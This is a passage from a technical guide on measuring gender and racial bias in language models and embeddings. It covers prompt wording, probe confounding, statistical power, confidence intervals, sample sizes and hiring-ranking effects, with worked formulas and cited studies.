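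The selection of sentences affected the scores even without any rewording. Selvam and colleagues drew 100 random samples from a test with about two million sentence pairs, each using a tenth of the test's occupations. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their order often depended on the sample. A test with millions of sentences can still be a small test if it has few occupations or, as here, only one template.

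In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), the choice of gendered words had a much smaller effect than the choice of template. Cutting the list from 94 word pairs to seven common ones made a few results lose significance, but the effect sizes stayed the same or rose slightly. Direct templates detected no bias in the larger BERT model on four character traits, while indirect templates detected bias on all four.

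Recent models answer more consistently, but their answers still vary too much to rely on a single wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. It worded the question in five equivalent ways, and 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. Unlike most such studies, it also repeated the identical question. Across three wordings 10.5% of the answers changed, and across three identical calls 6.3% did, so more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was ordinary variation between runs.

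Gan and colleagues then compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model. When all 200 statements went into one template, the score differed from the full benchmark's by an average of 10.63 percentage points. The difference was 1.86 points when the responses were spread at random over 360 templates, and 1.75 when they were sampled evenly from each of 18 conditions. Broad sampling was bound to do well because the full benchmark's score was the average over those same 360 templates. Still, the single-template error is large enough to be a good reason for writing many templates and using each one a few times.

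Changing a test's format can affect the measured bias more than any rewording. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models about one group at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and then about two at once ("Mary or James?"). They scored preferences from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. When handing out benefits and opportunities, Llama-3.1-70B showed no preference between women and men in the first format and a preference of 0.77 for women in the second. The two formats' results did not differ significantly when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. A test should use the format that matches the system, so a tool that rates résumés one by one should be asked about one group at a time, and a tool that picks a winner from a shortlist should be asked about two at once.

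Rewording a prompt can also change how often the model refuses to answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate the intelligence of people at given map coordinates. Reversing the rating scale raised the refusal rate from 10% to 61%, although the model didn't look more biased under the new wordings than the original. A gap computed only from the remaining answers would rest on a much smaller and possibly unusual set, so refusal rates belong in the report.

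Other rewordings change the question. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.47 between three wordings, which covered how many people hold a view, how common it is in public discussion, and whether people endorse it. These questions can have different answers, so it helps to check that two wordings mean the same thing before treating a disagreement between them as noise.

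### Deleting the gendered words

A dataset can also make a model look more biased than it is. One popular test trains a probe to distinguish nurses from professors using biographies from Bias in Bios, selected so that gender perfectly predicts profession. The probe learns to use gender as a shortcut. On new biographies where gender and profession are unrelated, it is only 63% accurate, compared with 93% for a probe trained on data without the correlation.

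Researchers had used this test to show that SHIFT, which switches off selected internal features of a model, can remove such a shortcut. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an online post, shows that a much simpler method does about as well. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr." from the biased training texts before training an ordinary probe raised accuracy to 93.7%, and to 89.2% in the group where the probe did worst.

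Those figures come from the first layer of a small model. At layer 4, the layer used in the original experiment, accuracy after deletion was 86.5%, so removing a few kinds of words recovered about four fifths of the loss. Most of the shortcut in this dataset is in words that a simple program can find. A method that removes it may only be detecting pronouns, so a good result here is weak evidence that the method would work on subtler signals of gender. A commenter on the post accepts the criticism but points out that deleting words requires knowing about the shortcut in advance, while SHIFT can reveal one nobody had noticed.

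Deleting gendered words works less well in languages that mark gender on more words. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the main character's gender from embeddings of stories and news items that 12 models had written. On full texts, the probes' area under the ROC curve was above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting names and direct gender terms lowered it by 0.23 to 0.37 in English and 0.32 to 0.34 in Chinese, but by no more than 0.04 in French. French also marks gender on adjectives and many nouns, which probably explains the smaller drop.

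Deleting the listed gendered words shows how much of a result depends on them, but it doesn't explain the signal that remains. In English, that signal could come from topics that correlate with gender in the collection, from a gendered word missing from the list, or from the way the models write about women and men.

### Checks that expose each fault

Most of these faults leave a trace that a small extra experiment can find.

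| Possible fault | Check | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The direction includes occupation | Project genderless sentences about different jobs, then re-estimate the direction with the same mix of jobs for women and men | The difference between jobs shrinks |
| Removing the direction damages other information | Train a scorer on texts about one gender only, then remove the direction | The gap within pairs grows |
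| The score reflects the mix of texts | Resample the collection to change the share of women in each job | The estimated bias changes with the share |
| The rewriter changes other properties | Compare the originals with their twice-rewritten versions | Their average scores differ |
| The rewriter's errors depend on direction | Compare length, tone and spelling within twice-rewritten pairs | The average differences aren't zero |
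| The result depends on the wording | Run several wordings, and repeat one of them unchanged | Answers vary more between wordings than between repeats |
| The result depends on a few words | Delete names, pronouns and titles | Most of the effect disappears |

Resampling is the most useful check for a finished measurement because it needs no new texts. But if the model treats women differently in different jobs, changing the mix of jobs can change the average effect even without confounding. It is therefore best to keep the number of texts for each job constant and change only the share of women in each job. If the estimated overall effect still changes, the cause is confounding.

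A probe needs a check of its own, because its overall accuracy can hide reliance on occupation. Kumar and colleagues look only at the texts that go against the correlation, here the male nurses and female engineers. They compare the probe's accuracy on these texts with that of a clean probe, trained within a single occupation:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of the clean probe}}\,\right|$$

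A probe that gets 60% of these texts right when a clean probe gets 90% has a score of 0.33. A score near zero means occupation isn't misleading the probe, though other properties might be.

The genderless sentences need the most careful interpretation because a difference between jobs can come from the dataset or the model. In the example with 100 texts, balancing the occupations reduces the nurse's projection from 0.51 to zero, so the whole difference came from the dataset. In a real model, "nurse" may still project further towards "female" than "engineer", even onto a direction estimated from well-made pairs. If the pairs are sound and the other checks pass, that remaining difference is an association in the model itself.

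## Choosing the sample and reading a null result

A test that finds no bias may mean that the model doesn't use the attribute, or only that the sample was too small or included too few texts that mention the attribute. Hai and Li worked out when a probe can distinguish these cases. They treat a bias test as a question of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. The same approach works for output gaps, with simpler calculations.

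### Pure pairs and mixed samples

Hai and Li score probes by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen text about a woman above a randomly chosen text about a man. Suppose three texts about women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three about men score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The text about a woman scores higher in eight of the nine combinations, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff between "female" and "male".

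Hai and Li built 340 sentence pairs for each attribute from contexts about professions, traits and activities, such as "The ___ works as a carpenter." They filled each context with two contrasting terms, such as "man" and "woman". They also filled the contexts with "person" and "individual", and labelled the resulting 680 neutral sentences at random. The six open models, all small and mostly old, were BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2.

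These pure pairs separated perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 for every model and attribute. Hai and Li then lowered the marked share, the fraction of texts that express the attribute, to 30%, so a sample of 300 sentences had 90 marked sentences and 210 neutral ones with random labels. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

A formula gives the highest AUC that any probe can reach, where α is the marked share:

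$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

The separation s is the distance between the two groups' average embeddings, in units of the scatter within each group. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula assumes that the embeddings in both groups are normally distributed with the same scatter, and that neutral texts lie halfway between the two averages.

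Its three terms cover the possible combinations when we draw one text with each label. If both are marked, they lie s apart. If only one is marked, they lie s/2 apart. If neither is, the comparison is a coin flip. When s is large, both values of Φ are practically 1, so a marked share of 0.3 gives:

$$0.09 \times 1 + 0.42 \times 1 + 0.49 \times 0.5 = 0.755$$

The measured separations ranged from about 8 to 40, easily large enough for this simplification. The trained probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 below 0.755 because their training data mixed only 90 informative sentences with 210 misleading ones.

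A perfect AUC on pure pairs can't be used to rank models either, because any separation above 4 gives an AUC above 0.997. GPT-2 XL on age, with a separation of 40, and Qwen on gender, with 8, get the same score. Templates also exaggerate the separation. When a language model paraphrased the pairs, the separation fell by 43% to 76% in the three models tested, although the AUC never dropped below 0.98.

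### How much of the fall is arithmetic

In the mixed sample, 70% of the labels are random, and no probe can predict a random label better than chance. This alone accounts for the fall from 1.000 to 0.755, since the model's embeddings of the marked sentences are identical in both tests. Scoring the probe only on marked sentences would remove the fall.

The same point weakens one of the paper's main results. Hai and Li used the formula to predict the AUC at nine marked shares, without fitting anything to those results, with a median error of 0.015. But at such large separations the formula reduces to ½ + α(2 − α)/2, which doesn't depend on the separation s. The good fit therefore confirms the arithmetic of dilution but is little evidence that the measured separations were right.

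Even a perfect score isn't evidence of bias, because the probe detects gender words rather than stereotypes. Hai and Li accept that their results concern embeddings, not harm.

The formula is still useful when the labels come from outside the text. For example, an employer may have each applicant's recorded gender, while only some of the cover letters reveal it. An AUC of 0.6 across all the letters might look like weak encoding of gender, when it is low because most letters don't mention gender.

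### When the right report is "underpowered"

If a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, its AUC on a separate test set still varies around 0.5 by chance. With n₁ texts in one group and n₀ in the other, the standard deviation is:

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 150 texts in each group, the standard error of the AUC under the null hypothesis is 0.033. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.033, or about 0.555. An ideal probe reaches 0.555 on average when the marked share is 5.6%, according to the formula for large separations, so at that share it has an even chance of passing the test.

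With 300 sentences and a marked share below about 5%, even an ideal probe will usually miss the attribute, however clearly the model encodes it. An AUC near 0.5 from such a sample should be reported as "underpowered", not "unbiased". Real probes need more marked text than ideal ones. In Hai and Li's tests on artificial data with a known separation, the marked share had to be 2 to 2.5 times as high as the theory required.

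More flexible classifiers don't help detect the attribute. In 72 tests on the six models, a linear probe detected it 69 times, a small neural network 53 times and a kernel classifier 46 times.

### False positives from repeated cross-validation

Many researchers use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. In the five-fold version, they divide the texts into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat this until they have scored every part. They may then repeat the whole process with new random divisions and average the results.

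Hai and Li ran this procedure on random noise, where every detection is false, with five divisions per sample. Treating the five results as independent gave false positives in 22% to 32% of samples instead of the intended 5%, because all five come from the same texts. Comparing the average with σ₀ itself lowered the rate to between 7% and 11%, which was still too high because the training sets overlap. Multiplying σ₀ by 1.4 lowered the rate to between 2% and 4%.

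That factor is specific to their procedure. Other procedures can use a permutation test, which involves shuffling the labels many times, rerunning everything (including the training) after each shuffle, and counting how often the AUC is at least as high as with the real labels. Duplicates have to be removed first. When Hai and Li drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so some were repeated, the false-positive rate was 12% even after the correction.

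The table shows how many sentences an ideal probe needs for an 80% chance of detection when the separation is large. The last column includes the factor of 1.4.

| Marked share | One separate test set | Repeated cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 125 |
| 10% | 230 | 450 |
| 5% | 870 | 1,700 |
| 2% | 5,300 | 10,300 |

Halving the marked share roughly quadruples the sample, so finding more texts that mention the attribute is usually cheaper than collecting more of everything.

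### Layers, context and stereotypes

On pure pairs, nearly every layer gave an AUC of about 1. Hai and Li compared all the layers of the smallest GPT-2 and of BERT on mixed samples for the four attributes. The last layer never came first, scoring 0.009 to 0.060 below the best one. This alone is weak evidence against the last layer, because if all 12 layers were equally good and the eight comparisons were independent, there would be about a 50% chance of the last layer never coming first. Stronger evidence is that layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight comparisons, which makes sense for a signal carried by single words.

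Hai and Li also tested training labels that correlate with context, a form of the confounding that tilts attribute directions. They resampled the training sentences so that gender correlated with whether a sentence described a profession or a trait. On balanced test sentences, the AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8, but the problem did not show up at all on pure pairs. Each figure comes from one random draw, and the AUC was higher at a correlation of 0.2 than at zero, so the experiment shows an overall drop but not how the drop grows with the correlation.

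Their last experiment comes closer to measuring stereotypes. It used 160 neutral sentences about 16 professions, nine held mostly by men and seven mostly by women. Probes trained only on the gender pairs separated the two sets of professions with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. Sentences like "The person works as a nurse" therefore tended to lie further towards "female" than the same sentences about a carpenter.

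Hai and Li report very small p-values for this, but they count the ten sentences about each profession as independent observations. If each profession counts as one observation, σ₀ is about 0.15. The highest AUC, from Qwen, would still be hard to explain by chance, but the lowest would not.

Probes trained directly on the neutral sentences reached an AUC of 1.000, which Hai and Li take to mean that the embeddings fully encode occupational stereotypes. But the same professions appeared in training and testing, so a probe could have learned which list each of the 16 professions belonged to. Testing on professions left out of training would show whether this happened.

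The leakage matters for real collections, where nurses' texts more often carry the label "female". When three quarters of the neutral labels matched the stereotype, the AUC stayed at 0.64 to 0.69 even with almost no marked text. A result above chance on such a collection may come from occupations alone.

### Intervals for paired output gaps

Every counterfactual pair expresses the attribute, so dilution affects output gaps only if the sample includes texts with nothing to rewrite. Those texts have a gap of zero and lower the average. If 30% of texts mention gender and their average gap is 0.10, the average over the whole collection is 0.03. Both averages belong in the report, along with the share of texts that mention the attribute.

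The uncertainty of an average gap comes from the spread of the gaps themselves:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the n gaps, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it applies equally to two versions of the same text. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the two versions' scores correlate at 0.875, and the average gap across 400 pairs is 0.02. The gaps then have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03. Ignoring the pairing would give an interval from about −0.01 to 0.05, which includes zero.

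Older advice on sample sizes can be too pessimistic. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) calculated that a test needs 11,903 examples to establish a gap of 5 percentage points in accuracy. The calculation uses a very cautious bound and assumes the largest possible variance. The usual formula for two separate groups gives about 1,540 even in the worst case, and pairing usually reduces this further. Ethayarajh also warns, correctly, that a measured bias of zero doesn't show that a system is unbiased.

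Confidence intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found them too narrow in simulations with up to 100 examples, including simulations of paired and clustered data. If changing the name alters none of 50 decisions, the normal interval for the share of altered decisions has zero width. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend for proportions, extends from 0 to about 7%.

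Some of the spread comes from the model's randomness. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a test of models that score CVs, compares demographic effects with the variation between repeated runs. Averaging several answers to each version reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller advises against reducing the noise by making the model less random, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

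### Pairs that share a template

Pairs from the same template aren't independent, which inflates the variance of the average gap by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of pairs per template, and ρ is the share of the variance in the gaps that lies between templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a ρ of 0.74 for a model's accuracy on maths problems made from templates. The standard deviation of scores across samples of 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem had its own template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

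For output gaps, ρ may be lower, because anything that makes a template score high in both versions cancels out. Only the variation between templates in the effect of gender remains. This variation can be large, since rewording a template can reverse a measured bias, and it has to be estimated from a pilot. Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

When each template has the same number of pairs, the simplest correction is to average the gaps within each template and treat those averages as the observations. A permutation test also treats each template as a unit, but doesn't assume a normal distribution. It flips the signs of all the gaps in a randomly chosen set of templates, recomputes the overall average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five templates there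 are only 32 sign patterns, so a two-sided p-value can't go below 2/32, or about 0.06, however many pairs each template has.

Other corrections also work less well when there are few templates. In Qiu's test with ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Widening the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from a pilot, raised it to 93%.

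Names cause the same problem if they recur across templates. A mixed-effects regression with separate random terms for templates and names can account for both.

### Several groups

With Asian, Black, Latino and White versions of each text, there are six comparisons between groups. If no gap exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 26%. An overall test can precede the six comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two conditions with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the conditions differ.

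For the separate comparisons, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/6, and accepts the comparisons with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, which suits a broad search for problems.

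Either correction has to cover every comparison made, not only those in the final report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this automatically. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg to a résumé ranker built on sentence embeddings. For paired data, it uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps by size and so limits the influence of outliers.

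### Showing that a gap is small

An equivalence test can show that the gap is small, which a non-significant result alone can't do. The tester chooses in advance the largest gap that would count as negligible, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran used such tests in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. As margins, they used gaps published in an earlier study of charitable aid: 0.090 points on a five-point rating and 0.067 positions in a ranking of four applicants.

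For hiring, the data ruled out a rating gap between Black and White names above 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The first set of rankings was too small to be conclusive. Additional rankings ruled out a penalty above 0.052 positions, but the decision to collect them was made after the first result was known, which weakens the evidence a little. In lending and triage, the smallest reliably detectable ranking gaps were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, both above the margin, so those results are underpowered.

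They also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check whether the analysis would find them. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

In another check, they reran part of the test with reworded instructions, and Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. This was because the schedule for the smaller sample had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. When they compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01. So any subsample has to keep both members of each pair.

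### A worked sample size

Suppose a system scores applications from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.02 would matter, and a pilot gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for the gaps. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent pairs is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1^2}{0.02^2} \approx 197$$

Here δ is the gap to be detected. Halving it to 0.01 would quadruple the number of pairs. If the pilot also gives a ρ of 0.3, the design effect changes the total as follows:

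| Pairs per template | Design effect | Templates needed | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 197 | 197 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 128 | 256 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 87 | 435 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 73 | 730 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 66 | 1,320 |

Pairs beyond the first five or ten per template add very little. Even an unlimited number of pairs wouldn't be enough with fewer than 59 templates (0.3 × 197). If writing templates takes the most work, five to ten pairs from each is a reasonable compromise.

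Comparing four groups with each other takes six tests. Testing each at 0.05/6 raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.64 and the number of independent pairs needed per comparison from 197 to 303. Every row of the table increases by the same proportion. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 needs about 214 independent pairs for an 80% chance of success if the true gap is zero, so a sample planned to detect a gap of 0.02 is nearly large enough to rule out a gap of that size.

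## Judging whether the dependence matters in search and hiring

Suppose a system scores applications from 0 to 1 and scores the women's versions 0.02 lower than the men's. The sample planned in the last section was large enough to detect such a gap, but whether the gap matters depends on how an employer uses the scores. It may matter a lot if only the highest scorers get an interview, but little if a recruiter reads every application anyway.

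### From a score gap to a lost place

Take scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, so that the gap is a tenth of a standard deviation. The employer interviews everyone above a fixed cutoff. These are the results for a low, a medium and a high cutoff:

| Women who pass | Men who pass | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 54.0% | 0.93 |
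| 15.9% | 18.4% | 0.86 |
| 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.79 |

The same gap reduces women's chances of an interview proportionally more when fewer interviews are available. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. Women's selection rate meets this threshold at the two lower cutoffs but falls below it at the highest.

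In a ranking, an applicant whose score drops by Δ falls behind everyone whose score lies in the interval just crossed. In a pool of N applicants, the number of places lost is roughly:

$$\text{places lost} \approx N \, f(s) \, \Delta$$

Here f(s) is the density of scores around the applicant's own score s. It is about 2 in the middle of the distribution above, so a drop of 0.02 moves the applicant down about four places in a pool of 100 and 40 in a pool of 1,000. Similarity scores from embeddings often fall within a narrower range. If their standard deviation were 0.03, a drop of only 0.003 would move the applicant down the same four places in a pool of 100.

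A large shift in an embedding can also leave every decision unchanged. The scorer may give the attribute direction no weight, or everyone may be too far from the cutoff for the shift to change the outcome.

### Reshuffling a list and favouring a group

Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, measured how much names affect a search model that keeps one vector per token instead of pooling them. For each token in the query, such a model finds the best match in the document, and the score is the sum of these matches:

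$$S(Q,D) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Here q_i is the vector of query token i and d_j the vector of document token j, both scaled to length 1. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", changing Jasmine to Neha in an otherwise identical profile lowered the score from 2.72 to 2.47. The name was almost never the best match for query words like "who", so it probably affected the score mainly by changing the vectors of the words around it through attention. Over 55,440 swaps, scores changed by 9.7% on average.

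Kong then simulated rankings. The profiles in each pool had different qualifications but the same name, and the simulation changed that name to another across the whole pool. The names came from five pairs, each with one typically White and one typically Black name. Kong ran 200 trials for each pool size.

| Candidates in the pool | Average change in place | Trials in which the top candidate changed |
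|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 17.0% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 25.0% |
| 50 | 4.2 | 45.5% |

Larger pools usually have more candidates with nearly the same score as the top candidate, so a small shift in scores is more likely to change who ranks first.

The 45.5% measures how unstable the ranking is when the name changes, and it should not be read as a rate of discrimination. All the candidates in a pool shared one name, so nobody could gain at the expense of someone from another group. The order changed because the new name affected some profiles more than others. If a name lowered every profile's score by the same amount, the simulation would show no change, even though candidates with that name would lose places in a mixed pool.

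A large score change after a name swap is not necessarily caused by the race the name suggests. In a smaller test in the same study, swaps between typically White and typically Black names changed scores by 11.4% on average, but replacing a name with an invented word such as "Zephyrox" changed them by 13.7%. Replacing a number changed them by only 1.5%. Gender may play some part, since swaps between a male and a female name changed scores 1.21 times as much as swaps within a gender.

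Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, found similar reshuffling in a résumé ranker that uses the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. For each of five jobs, they compared a neutral version of 100 applicants with nine demographic versions, such as an older woman with a disability. The average score shifts were only 0.0013 to 0.0074, but applicants moved 4.3 to 5.3 places on average, and 8% to 16% of the top ten dropped out.

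Yashwant and colleagues rightly conclude that stable scores don't guarantee stable ranks, but their figures exaggerate the contrast. The score shifts are signed averages, in which rises and falls cancel, while the average change in rank counts every move. They also ranked each demographic version only against applicants with the same version. Ten of every 100 applicants therefore reached the top ten in every version, so their ratio, modelled on the four-fifths rule, can't show that one group gets fewer places. Each version also combined several attributes, so even a real effect would be hard to assign to one of them.

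A test for group advantage has to either change one applicant at a time while keeping the competitors fixed, or use pools that mix the groups.

### Comparing demographic effects with noise

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* used 572 real CVs for 11 jobs. It changed one CV at a time by adding a name or a line such as "Gender: Female" to the top, then compared the new score with the other applicants' unchanged scores. The researchers also scored the unaltered CVs seven times to see how much the results varied without any changes. JEV and Laya are decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. The table shows the share of top-five CVs that dropped out of the top five.

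| Model | Identical rerun | "Gender: Male" added | "Gender: Female" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Laya | 0.0% | 17.6% | 15.7% |

GPT-6 Luna's shortlists were unstable, but this instability isn't evidence of gender bias. When "Gender: Female" was added, 37% of shortlisted women lost their place. Adding "Gender: Male" had exactly the same effect, and nearly 30% of CVs lost their place when nothing had changed. Someone who tested only "Gender: Female" could mistake the instability for bias. It is still a serious problem for applicants, because who gets shortlisted depends partly on the run.

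GPT-6.1 Sol appears more stable with an added line than without one, probably because the reruns rescored the whole pool, while the demographic test rescored only one CV. A closer baseline would rescore one unaltered CV against fixed competitors.

Laya always gives the same score to the same text, so identical reruns aren't enough as a baseline. Any added line disturbed its rankings, including lines for the reference groups. Depending on the demographic edit, between 11.8% and 23.5% of shortlisted CVs dropped out, but the two gender lines differed by only about one CV. The test therefore also needs a baseline with an uninformative added line, such as a reference number.

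Noise can also hide bias. Repeated scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points out of 100 in GPT-6 Luna and 0.5 in JEV. With 572 CVs scored once in each version, this noise alone means that a test would usually miss a gap below about 0.7 points in Luna but could detect one of about 0.08 in JEV. The study found significant score gaps in JEV but none in Luna, which we would expect even if both models had the same small bias.

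JEV's significant gaps were also small, at most 0.37 points. With male names, 8.2% of shortlisted CVs dropped out of the top five, compared with 2.7% with female names, a difference of about three CVs over all 11 jobs. A platform that screens millions of applications should not ignore that difference, though an employer with 11 vacancies might reasonably do so.

### WEAT and SEAT

Many papers measure bias in embeddings with an association test and never look at a decision. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It tests whether words like "nurse" are closer to female words and words like "engineer" closer to male ones. With A as a set of female words such as "she" and B as a set of male words, the association of a word x is:

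$$s(x,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(x,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(x,b)$$

The test adds up the associations of the stereotypically female words X_f and subtracts those of the stereotypically male words X_m:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{x\in X_f} s(x,A,B) \;-\; \sum_{x\in X_m} s(x,A,B)$$

Published scores often use averages instead of sums and divide by a standard deviation. The Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT), which May and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same formula to the embeddings of short sentences such as "This is a nurse."

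These tests are closer to an attribute direction than they look, because we can rewrite the association as a dot product:

$$s(x,A,B) = \hat{x}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\hat{a} \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\hat{b}\right)$$

The hats mark vectors scaled to length 1. The part in brackets is the difference between the mean vectors for female and male words, and s is the dot product of x̂ with that difference. WEAT therefore measures how far apart "nurse" and "engineer" are along a gender direction estimated from a word list. The formula contains no query, classifier or cutoff, so we can't use it to determine whether any output depends on that direction.

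There is only weak evidence that association scores predict bias in applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) states its conclusion in the title. "Intrinsic" means measured inside the model, without an application.

*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods for reducing gender bias in two older models, BERT and ALBERT. In BERT, Context-debias greatly lowered the SEAT score but raised another bias score, which compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences like "_ is a doctor." Sent-debias raised the SEAT score and lowered the other. A developer could therefore report success or failure with either method, depending on which score they chose.

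They then trained classifiers on top of the original and altered models to predict professions from biographies and to detect toxic comments. None of the three methods consistently reduced the gap between women and men in the share of true cases that the classifier found. Sent-debias did significantly reduce the output gap within counterfactual pairs, probably because it removes gender from the sentence vector that the classifier uses. Deleting gendered words from the classifier's own training texts, or adding copies with those words swapped, generally helped more.

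Tokpo and colleagues also discuss two papers from 2022. Steed and colleagues found that bias in the original RoBERTa model contributed little to bias after fine-tuning. Tokpo and colleagues object that Steed's team used a bias score that doesn't suit one of the methods it tested, but Tokpo's own results agree with that finding. Orgad and colleagues found that an association score can miss gender information that a probe detects.

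The occupation experiment by An and colleagues showed that the link exists in at least one system. An association test can therefore help in choosing which occupations to examine first, but it is a poor basis for approving a hiring system or ranking embedding models by fairness.

### Anonymised applications

An application may reveal the attribute even without names, pronouns and titles. The remaining questions are how easily a model can recover the attribute and whether the model's decisions change as a result.

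*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compared nine embedding models, from the older fastText and GloVe to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with an original and a gender-scrubbed version of a short biography. A small neural network predicted gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy from the originals and 74.5% to 80.2% from the scrubbed versions, compared with about 50% for guessing. The network also received structured data such as education and experience, so some of the accuracy that remained after scrubbing may come from that data rather than the biographies.

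They then trained a scorer for each embedding model on suitability scores that the dataset's creators had deliberately biased by gender. With the original biographies, only 19 to 25 of the 100 highest-scoring applicants were women. With the scrubbed biographies, whichever gender had fewer places in the top 100 held 40 to 48 of them. The dataset also includes unbiased scores, which show who deserved a place. With the original biographies, the scorers' top 100 included 90% to 98% of the deserving men but only 35% to 47% of the deserving women. After scrubbing, it included 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women.

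Scrubbing removed most of the imbalance, although gender remained fairly easy to predict. Gender was most predictable from the scrubbed embeddings of text-embedding-3-large, yet its top 100 was more balanced than those of seven other models. The order of the models is uncertain because each result comes from one final training run and the settings differed between models. Even so, these results are a good reason not to choose an embedding model by its leakage alone. The scorers could pick up gender from the embeddings, and using it helped them predict the training scores because those scores were biased.

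Anonymisation can also fail because of the software that writes the application. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names and had language models write a résumé for each pair. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered word forms, for example changing "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater".

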